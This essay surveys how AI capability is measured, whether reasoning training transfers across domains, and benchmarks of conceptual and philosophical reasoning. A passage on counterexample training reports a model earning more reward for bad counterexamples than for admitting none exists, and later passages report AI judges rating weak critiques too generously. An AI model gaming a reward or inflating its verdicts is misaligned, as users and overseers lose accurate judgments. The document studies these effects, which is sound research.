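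ADeLe, a method for predicting which tasks a model can do, starts from the tasks instead. Its researchers chose 18 dimensions, including attention and reasoning, and rated how much of each a question requires. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* reports these ratings for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers use a model's results on these questions to calculate its ability level on each dimension.

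*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example with four dimensions. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 attempts a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second dimension and the model has only 2. Adding up the numbers would wrongly suggest that the model will succeed, since its abilities total 9 and the demands only 5.

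ADeLe's ratings gave better predictions than several automated alternatives, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because the researchers chose the dimensions in advance, and a model that is strong on one may be strong on most of the others.

ADeLe may also help with the long-running dispute over whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that researchers who disagree have often used tests of very different difficulty. Some "reasoning" benchmarks need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and specialised knowledge. A model can pass the first kind and fail the second, which gives both sides evidence for their view.

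### The missing unit of capability

Even if an ability were perfectly general, measuring how much of it a model had gained would require a unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no such unit. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each step represents the same amount of change, but test scores don't work this way. A rise from 40% to 60% on a mathematics test might take a small or large improvement in mathematics, depending on the questions.

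The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the S-shaped curve that it assumes for every benchmark. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models is much more reliable, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking.

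The direction of the scale can also shift as the mix of benchmarks changes. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks developers trained reasoning models to do. If the mix moves towards what new models are good at, those models will seem to have gained more general capability than they have. This could account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though according to the essay the evidence is far from conclusive.

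There is also no neutral mixture of tests. The essay suggests that a bat scientist would find human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious. A general factor exists for people because human brains are fairly similar to one another, and one exists for language models for the same reason, but the two factors need not be the same. Saying that one model is a stronger reasoner than another can therefore be a reasonable claim about a set of tests, but saying that it is twice as strong has no clear meaning.

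### Evidence that would separate the explanations

It would help to study whether models have one ability or many by comparing models that have the same size, release date, budget and training text, and differ only in the random numbers that started their training. More correlations of the usual kind will not settle the question. If the matched models that were better at algebra were also better at law, the cause could not be size, release date, budget or training text, but it could still be Thomson's small skills.

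Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If the factor exists only because developers work on many abilities at once, these scores should not follow it, because nobody will have paid to improve them. However, it is hard to know what counts as unusual when developers do not disclose all their training data. Researchers also tend to notice new benchmarks because leading models do badly on them, which would make the factor look weaker than it is.

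There may be a statistical way to tell Spearman's theory from Thomson's. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* points out that if a few factors produce the scores on many tests, the scores should lie close to a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. If there are more skills than tests, the scores need not lie near such a surface. The idea is tentative, and random error in the scores would make the difference harder to detect.

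Experiments on the models' internals could be more decisive, and Kearns recommends them as a next step. Researchers can sometimes identify the parts of a network that a task depends on and disable them. If a single mechanism is responsible for reasoning, disabling it should make the model worse at proofs, legal analysis and moral argument all at once, while leaving abilities such as spelling mostly intact. If Thomson is right, disabling any one small part should make the model slightly worse at a scattered set of tasks.

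A developer can run a similar test on a larger scale by training a model to improve in one domain and measuring how its performance changes in the others. If all the domains depend on one shared ability, the model should improve in all of them, provided that the training improves that ability and not just familiarity with the domain. In a contingent world, the model should improve only in the domains the developer worked on. Under Thomson's model, each domain should improve according to how many of the newly trained skills it uses.

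## Whether training in one domain improves reasoning in others

Training experiments can show cause and effect, which correlations cannot, because they compare a model with itself before and after training. If researchers train a model only on algebra and its law score changes by more than chance, the algebra training must have caused the change. But the experiment doesn't show what the training changed. The model may reason better, or it may only have learned to put its answer where the grading program reads it.

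### Transfer in people

Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for more than a century. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. Their estimates improved, but the improvement carried over only partly and unevenly to other shapes and sizes. Thorndike came to believe that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

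Later research has mostly found weak evidence of "far transfer", or transfer between tasks with little in common. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed research on whether chess, music and memory training improve other mental abilities or school results. Better-designed studies found smaller effects, and the effects nearly vanished when the control group also did an engaging activity.

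Teaching people general rules has worked better. Nisbett and colleagues reported in *Teaching Reasoning* (1987) that even brief instruction in the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday events. A course in formal logic improved reasoning about "if" statements much less.

Philosophers of education have a similar dispute about critical thinking. In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), John McPeck argued that thinking is always about something in particular and that fields differ in what they count as a good reason, so schools have no general skill to teach. Robert Ennis thought that some principles, such as looking for alternative explanations, do apply in many fields, although applying them takes knowledge of the subject. The results of Nisbett and colleagues fit Ennis's view better, because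 people applied a rule to topics they had not practised. But learning one widely useful rule is a much smaller change than becoming a better reasoner in general.

### Mathematics training in one model

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested over 20 downloadable models that other developers had trained to reason, mostly about mathematics. They compared each model before and after that training on three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and healthcare exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

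They summarised the results in a transferability index. The relative gain on a test is the rise in the score divided by the old score, and

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

If training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 50, a gain of 25%, and its law score from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the index is 40. A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics.

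All nine SFT models listed had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. The contrast is weaker on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index and several scored higher than SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement learning model whose index was only 10.

The models also had different starting points, because many of the SFT models began as versions that already followed instructions well, so their scores had further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on a test of following instructions, while SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4. They ended up almost equally good at the task, even though OpenThinker2-7B has a bad index and SimpleRL-7B has a good one.

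To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, limited to those with the right final answer. The RLVR copy made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
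| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
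| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR copy improved on every test, including the non-mathematical ones. The SFT copy improved almost as much in mathematics and science, but it got worse at coding and its scores dropped drastically on the last three tests.

The collapse probably doesn't mean that the copy lost the underlying abilities. The finished Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained for general use, has a mode in which it thinks at length before answering. It scores 2.6 on CoQA and 5.5 on HaluEval with this mode on, compared with 44.1 and 70.7 with it off. Long thinking evidently sharply lowers scores on tests that expect a short answer, and SFT had taught the copy to think at length about everything. When Huan and colleagues asked the copy for a resignation email, it produced over 3,000 repetitive tokens (word fragments) while deliberating about the instructions.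 But long thinking can't be the whole explanation, because another copy, trained to imitate solutions written with the thinking mode off, also did badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

RLVR changed the model less than SFT did. On MATH500, by a standard measure, the model's word choices had moved 0.084 from the base model's after RLVR and 0.372 after SFT on the solutions written without thinking. Part of this difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network and was 50 times as high in the SFT runs as in the RLVR run.

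### Checking the index

The paper gives the RLVR copy an index of 79.6 on the other reasoning tests, but 87% of that comes from one test, ACPBench, so it doesn't mean that four fifths of the copy's improvement in mathematics carried over to the other tests in general. The base model scored only 10.7 on ACPBench, so the rise to 65.4 counts as a relative gain of 511%. The gains on science, coding and healthcare were 35%, 37% and 7%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15.

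The printed figures also contain mistakes. The SFT copy in the table has a printed index of 68.6, but applying the index's formula to the individual scores gives 86. The same calculation gives 84 for the RLVR copy, so the index slightly favours SFT. The paper also prints an average of 60.0 for the RLVR copy on these four tests, but the four scores average 51.0. The printed 5.1-point lead over SFT fits the lower average far better.

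The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there also distorts it. The copy trained to imitate solutions written without thinking improved least in mathematics, and its index is 741.5.

The individual scores are better evidence, and they still favour RLVR. For example, coding scores rose by 11 points after RLVR and fell by 8 after SFT. The individual scores also show that science performance can rise by 15 points after training on mathematics alone.

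### Which domains gain from which

If training on mathematics improves a general ability, training on other subjects should improve it too, and every subject should benefit. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), using six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They used RLVR to train a separate copy of a model for each domain, on 3,000 problems from that domain, and another copy on all six sets together.

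The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science whichever domain it had trained on, but it improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when the training included them. Training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests far more than on hard ones. The copy of the model trained on all the domains did about as well in each as the copy trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

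*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems are about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The table shows the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
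| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, compared with 98% after training on the logic puzzles. If every kind of training improved a single reasoning ability, the results would not be this uneven.

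The order of training mattered too. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When the order was reversed, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. Its science score had been 38% before the mathematics training, so it lost much of what it had gained from training in science.

Other experiments showed transfer between subjects that look unrelated. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, built programs that generate endless new problems of over 100 kinds and used them to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some scores fell slightly, such as a drop of 2.2 points on abstract visual puzzles after games training. Yet in a separate test on a kind of game the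 model had not practised, games training raised its score only from 0% to 3.3%, so what it learned that helped with algebra was probably not skill at games.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that mathematics training helps with puzzles and hurts coding. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it raised the average puzzle score from 9.1 to 24.1 and lowered the average coding score from 67.5 to 60.6. But the score fell on only one of the two coding tests, from 64.8 to 39.2, and rose on the other from 70.1 to 82.0. A decline in programming ability would not easily explain both changes.

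### Learning the answer format

One explanation for such odd results is that training often changes how a model presents its answers. A marking program usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box or between two tags. A model that solves the problem but puts the answer elsewhere gets no credit. Base models have had little training in following instructions, so almost any training with an automatic checker can teach them to put their answers in the expected place, which raises their scores in every subject.

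Starting scores in several experiments suggest that some of the measured gain came from models learning to give answers that the scoring program could read. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested science with GPQA, where guessing among four options would earn 25%. The model scored about 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it, which is still worse than guessing.

The puzzle results of Li and colleagues have a similar problem. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the base model scored 0.3. It reached 21 after mathematics training and 31 after coding training, but a version that already followed instructions scored 31.5 without extra training. On knights and knaves puzzles, mathematics training raised the base model's score from a more believable 17.9 to 26.7, which is a smaller rise but better evidence of transfer.

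Li and colleagues also measured the effect of format directly by changing the template, the fixed text around each question. After training on knights and knaves, the instruction-following version scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the template it had trained on and 1.8 with another. The base version's score had fallen sharply on one coding test after mathematics training, but its score on that test ranged from 3.0 to 64.4 depending on the template. Format could therefore explain most of the apparent harm to coding, although the instruction-following version also lost 5 and 9 points on the two coding tests after mathematics training.

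Format problems can also hide transfer. Cheng and colleagues tested a mathematics-trained model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) that solved 47.5% of AIME problems but scored 0.5 out of 100 on Zebra puzzles. The puzzle scoring gives partial credit, so even a poor solver should have scored higher. The scoring program quite possibly could not read most of the model's answers.

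Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest separation of format from reasoning in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical claims by finding counterexamples, first with SFT and then with RLVR. Its score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 65%, but the original model had failed mainly because it did not follow the answer template, and SFT alone raised the score to 55%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model already presented its answers correctly and scored 83%. SFT made no real difference to that score (82%), and RLVR raised it to 88%. This suggests a real improvement of about 5 points, roughly a tenth of the 52-point gain on MATH500. The transfer was also between closely related tasks, from one kind of mathematics to another.

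### Drawing out what pre-training taught

Format can't easily explain why mathematics, code and science gain more than logic and tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so models already have abilities in those domains that training in any domain can draw out. They suggest that the data contains few logic puzzles, so models have to learn that skill from scratch. This is a hypothesis, because they inferred what the data contained without measuring it.

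The way RLVR works makes the idea plausible. Most of these experiments use GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's value is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right attempts get +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the attempts with positive values more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

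In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR lets models solve problems that their base models can't. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where base models overtook the trained versions as k grew. They concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't expand the range of problems they can solve.

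Cheng and colleagues reproduced this on AIME problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. But at 32 billion parameters the base model never caught up, and on Zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead at both sizes. They also describe work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that longer training could lead to strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. Pass@k is an imperfect measure of which problems a model can solve, because it depends on how randomly the model samples words and counts a lucky final answer as a success.

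The best evidence that training draws out ability a model already has comes from experiments with useless rewards. Cheng and colleagues describe studies in which models improved substantially at mathematics after training with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or on a single example. If random rewards can raise a mathematics score, a rise after logic training is weak evidence that the logic training taught the model any mathematics. The gains in these studies were large in Qwen models and much smaller in other model families. Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size on generated mathematics problems. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model 1.1.

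The subject of the training questions may also matter less than it seems when a teacher model is involved. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students trained this way on code or science questions generally improved at mathematics, even though they saw no mathematics questions. The feedback apparently passed on some of the teacher's mathematical ability. In experiments that use a teacher, such as the SFT experiment by Huan and colleagues, researchers therefore cannot infer what the model learned from the subject of the questions alone.

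### Shared procedures

The explanation closest to the idea of a general ability is that models learn procedures that are useful in many subjects. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four such procedures: checking one's work, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model of similar size on an arithmetic game, and Qwen improved much more. Before the training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of the four procedures before training it on the game, it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama must have been learning the procedures rather than the solutions.

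Their experiment shows that such habits help a model learn a task, but not whether a model that picks them up in one subject uses them in another. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example where this seems to happen. They trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. On a chemistry problem about gases in equilibrium, one of these models used a program to calculate the pressures, then checked them by using them to recalculate the equilibrium constant.

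The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% on questions from many subjects, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary version without the tool. Giving the ordinary version the tool without any training lowered its score to 52.3%, so the training mattered. On GPQA, where a calculation helps less often, the gain was only about 3 points. This fits Thorndike's view well, because the chemistry and mathematics problems both involve calculations that a program can do.

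But general habits can't be the main thing that models learn from RLVR. Knights-and-knaves puzzles test checking and backtracking well, since the usual method is to assume that someone is a knight, follow the consequences, and start again after a contradiction. If mathematics training had greatly improved these habits, it should have raised the logic score of the model that Yang and colleagues trained by much more than 9 points. Perhaps the model acquired the habits but could not apply them to these puzzles, which is how Ennis would explain the result.

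All three explanations are probably partly right. Format explains many of the largest gains, especially where the base model started below chance. Drawing out existing ability best explains why some subjects improve after almost any training. Shared procedures probably explain some of the remaining gains, most clearly when the procedure is specific, such as writing a program. The experiments therefore suggest something between a purely "deep" world, in which one ability governs everything, and a purely "contingent" one, in which nothing carries over.

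### Larger models and other kinds of reward

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used much smaller Qwen models. Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds within this range. Cheng and colleagues found very similar transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' larger tool-using model also improved outside mathematics, gaining about 8 points on GPQA. Zouak and colleagues call scale the most important question they leave open.

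Leading models are larger than these small ones and have already had reinforcement learning in many subjects. That training has taught them how to present an answer and has presumably drawn out much of what they learned in pre-training. If mathematics training improves small models in other subjects mainly in these two ways, extra mathematics training should improve a leading model less in those subjects. However, the pass@k results suggest that larger models may learn more new strategies from RLVR, and those strategies could carry over to other subjects. An experiment on a leading model would be needed to find out whether this outweighs the smaller gains from the other two.

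The experiments also reward and test checkable answers. Even the philosophy questions in Chen and colleagues' evaluation come from a dataset with reference answers. *MARO* (2026) trains models through interaction in simulated societies instead of on exam questions. The models typically gained 2.5 to 3.3 points in mathematics and in following instructions, and less on tests of knowledge. This is modest transfer from social situations to checkable tasks, but a user who wants to rely on a model's judgment in ethics needs transfer from checkable tasks to ethical questions.

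Training one skill can also damage a related one. Zouak and colleagues used SFT to train a model only on false claims and counterexamples. When they then asked it whether true theorems were true or false, it called 70% of them false. RLVR repaired much of the damage, but how much depended on the reward. With the prompt style from training, the original model recognised 27% of true theorems and the SFT version recognised none. RLVR that rewarded only successful refutations raised this to 66%, while RLVR that also gave partial credit raised it to only 33%. With partial credit, the model earned more reward for a bad counterexample than for admitting that there might not be one. The two RLVR versions were about equally good at refuting false claims, so testing only that skill would not have shown which was better at judging whether a claim is true.

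## Judging arguments when no answer can be checked

Nobody can check a conclusion about whether it is possible to wrong the unborn, so philosophy tutors mark essays on such questions by how well the student argues. Cooper and colleagues built a test of conceptual reasoning on the same idea. They think people can evaluate an argument more easily, and with less controversy, than a conclusion, especially if the argument responds to a particular text.

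Cooper and colleagues use the example of utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of good are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has not mentioned infinity, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. Her readers can agree on this whether or not they are utilitarians. Cooper and colleagues also point out that opposing sides in philosophy often agree on which arguments are important, even though philosophers have settled few of their large debates.

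### Rating a critique

Each item in the dataset has a position, a critique of it, and expert ratings of the critique from 0 to 1. The centrality rating is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. The strength rating is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives how far the critique refutes the whole position.

In the opening case, the model attacked the premise that nobody can wrong a person who does not yet exist. The argument depends on this premise, so the critique's centrality would be 1. If the model's reasons should halve a reader's confidence in the premise, the critique's strength would be 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength would also be 0.5. If the model had only asserted the opposite, or said that most philosophers disagree, the strength would be close to 0. Experts also rate how correct and clear a critique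 is, how much padding it has, and how well it keeps to a single issue. They then give an overall rating that starts from the product.

One item concerns the is-ought gap, the idea that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The position is that this argument bridges the gap: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual.

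According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. According to a second critique, the problem is the other premise, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. This premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

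Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise describes a belief. That is why the critique fails, but the model went on to call the critique devastating. This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, though Cooper and colleagues consider this kind of error fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong verdict without thinking very much. Showing models some examples of rated critiques made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

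### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset is now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). By August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. It is the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues calculate from three tests. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two work at Anthropic.

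| Test | Weight | What the model does | What counts as success | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a position | Agreement with experts | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | Logical consistency | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | About 100 |

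Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

In ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), separate copies of a model are asked about related claims. For example, one copy might give the probability that fish are conscious, and another the probability that both fish and insects are. The second probability should not be higher than the first. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

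DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is about choices by agents who have copies or whose behaviour others can predict. The classic case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Philosophers disagree about what to do, but a question about what a particular decision theory recommends has a correct answer. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and do not count towards the score.

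A model that reached the ceiling on all three tests would have an index score of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The comparison predates the model that OpenAI released on 3 September, which has the highest general capability score in Epoch AI's *Models*.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. The questions have checkable answers, even though their subject is philosophical. Most of them are also original, so the score is good evidence that models can draw correct conclusions from the facts of an unfamiliar puzzle. LMCA tests whether models can weigh considerations, and the best models still score well below its ceiling. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will begin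 to level off near the ceiling around August 2027.

### Whether generally better models judge better

The 2025 version of the dataset had 951 rated critiques, and Cooper and colleagues used it to rank about 40 models. They compared pairs of critiques of the same position, and a model that put a pair in the wrong order received an error equal to the gap between the two expert ratings. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques gives an error of nearly 1, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. GPT-5 had the lowest average error, at 0.080. GPT-3.5 had 0.158, only slightly better than the 0.173 for random ratings.

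Newer and larger models generally did better, and the ranking resembled those from general benchmarks. It could easily have been different if developers had trained their best models more heavily to please users, or made them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. The result therefore supports the view that conceptual reasoning improves along with other abilities. However, almost any test would rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-5, and the dataset could not reliably separate models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4, in fifth place, had an error of 0.098, and its margin of error overlapped with GPT-5's.

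Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are exceptions to the pattern in the 2026 index. They do better than their developers' other models on many benchmarks, but not on this index. Anthropic's case is weak evidence of a separate ability, because Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a general capability score of 163 and Opus 5 a score of 162, and such a small lead could disappear on a different selection of tests. Fable 5's index score also includes Opus 5's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused.

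Tests of long thinking gave stronger evidence against a single ability. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode. The reasoning mode reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and all the changes were small compared with the margins of error. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

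The comparison can't fully support that guess. In some pairs, both versions were the same trained network with only a setting changed. Mathematics training could have improved that network's judgment in both modes, and the comparison would not have shown it. The researchers also prompted every model to think step by step, so even the versions without a reasoning mode wrote out some reasoning.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared step-by-step reasoning with giving a rating immediately. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050 and that of a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, from 0.108 to 0.100. The evaluation was small, but it suggests that working through an argument helps a strong model judge it. The 2025 result casts doubt only on the extra benefit of a mode developed for mathematics and code.

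### Whose judgment the scores measure

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high LMCA score largely means agreeing with her. To test how much her ratings reflected personal taste, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They resolved most of their large disagreements to within 0.3. As the method requires, they also largely agreed on one critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion.

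Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and the government removes another person's legs soon after birth, it would be odd to call only the second one unfree. Four raters gave the critique overall scores ranging from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the example.

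Background knowledge also makes arguments harder to rate. One critique in the dataset relies on a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody in particular. This is close to the premise about unborn people in the opening case. Many people find the view intuitive, but it faces serious objections. The raters tried to weigh its initial appeal against those objections and did not always agree on the right balance. Experts rating the model's reply about future generations would have to make the same judgment.

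The experts still agreed with one another more than the best model agreed with them. On the 209 critiques in the earlier dataset that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, his ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the parts of the rubric, while GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. But the raters are colleagues, so their agreement may reflect shared blind spots. The researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results. And because models are scored on their agreement with the experts, a model that understood an argument better than the experts did would lose points for disagreeing with them.

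A model might also agree with the experts for bad reasons. Long critiques written by the research team are almost always strong, and critiques written by models are more often weak, so a model could score well just by recognising the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested for a version of this problem. After training on expert ratings, Qwen closed about half its gap with Opus 4.8 on unseen critiques. It kept this improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not simply memorised their phrasing, though it may still rely on cues that survive rewording.

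ACCoRD avoids these problems because it does not require anyone to judge an argument. But consistency is a much weaker standard than truth. The crank who sees a secret committee behind every election is consistent, and so is a model that gives both claims about animal consciousness a probability of 50%. Cooper and colleagues mainly treat inconsistency as a warning that a model's reasoning on a subject is unreliable. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate AI forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes. A forecaster that gave both main parties a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election had to be wrong about at least one of them. Researchers can later check a consistent forecaster's predictions against the results, but they may never be able to check a view about animal consciousness.

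### Models that are too generous

Before its extra training, Qwen rated bad critiques far too highly. It gave an average rating of 0.72 to model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and it rated 29% of them at least 0.9. It rated only 10% of equally bad human-written critiques that highly. After training, it rated none in either group that highly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem with model-written critiques, since the researchers had selected some of them because other AI judges tended to overrate them.

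The LMCA score does not penalise a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Every rating is 0.4 too high, but the correlation is perfect. Cooper and colleagues preferred measures that work this way because a model with little understanding of the arguments could do well on other measures by guessing how good critiques are on average, which is not the skill they want to test. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average rating.

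A user can ignore a uniform bias when asking which of two objections is better, but not when asking whether a single objection succeeds. The user in the opening case asked for a verdict on one argument, so they can't ignore the bias either.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) found the same generosity in a different task. A model gave a counterexample to a simple definition, another copy of the model repaired the definition, and the process repeated. One chain began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game but not for fun. All five human raters accepted it, as did Claude Opus 4.5, the model used as a judge. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted this too, citing psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said it was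 not a game.

The raters were the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy. On average, they accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with 108 of the raters' 300 verdicts, and in 96 of those cases it had accepted a counterexample that the rater had rejected.

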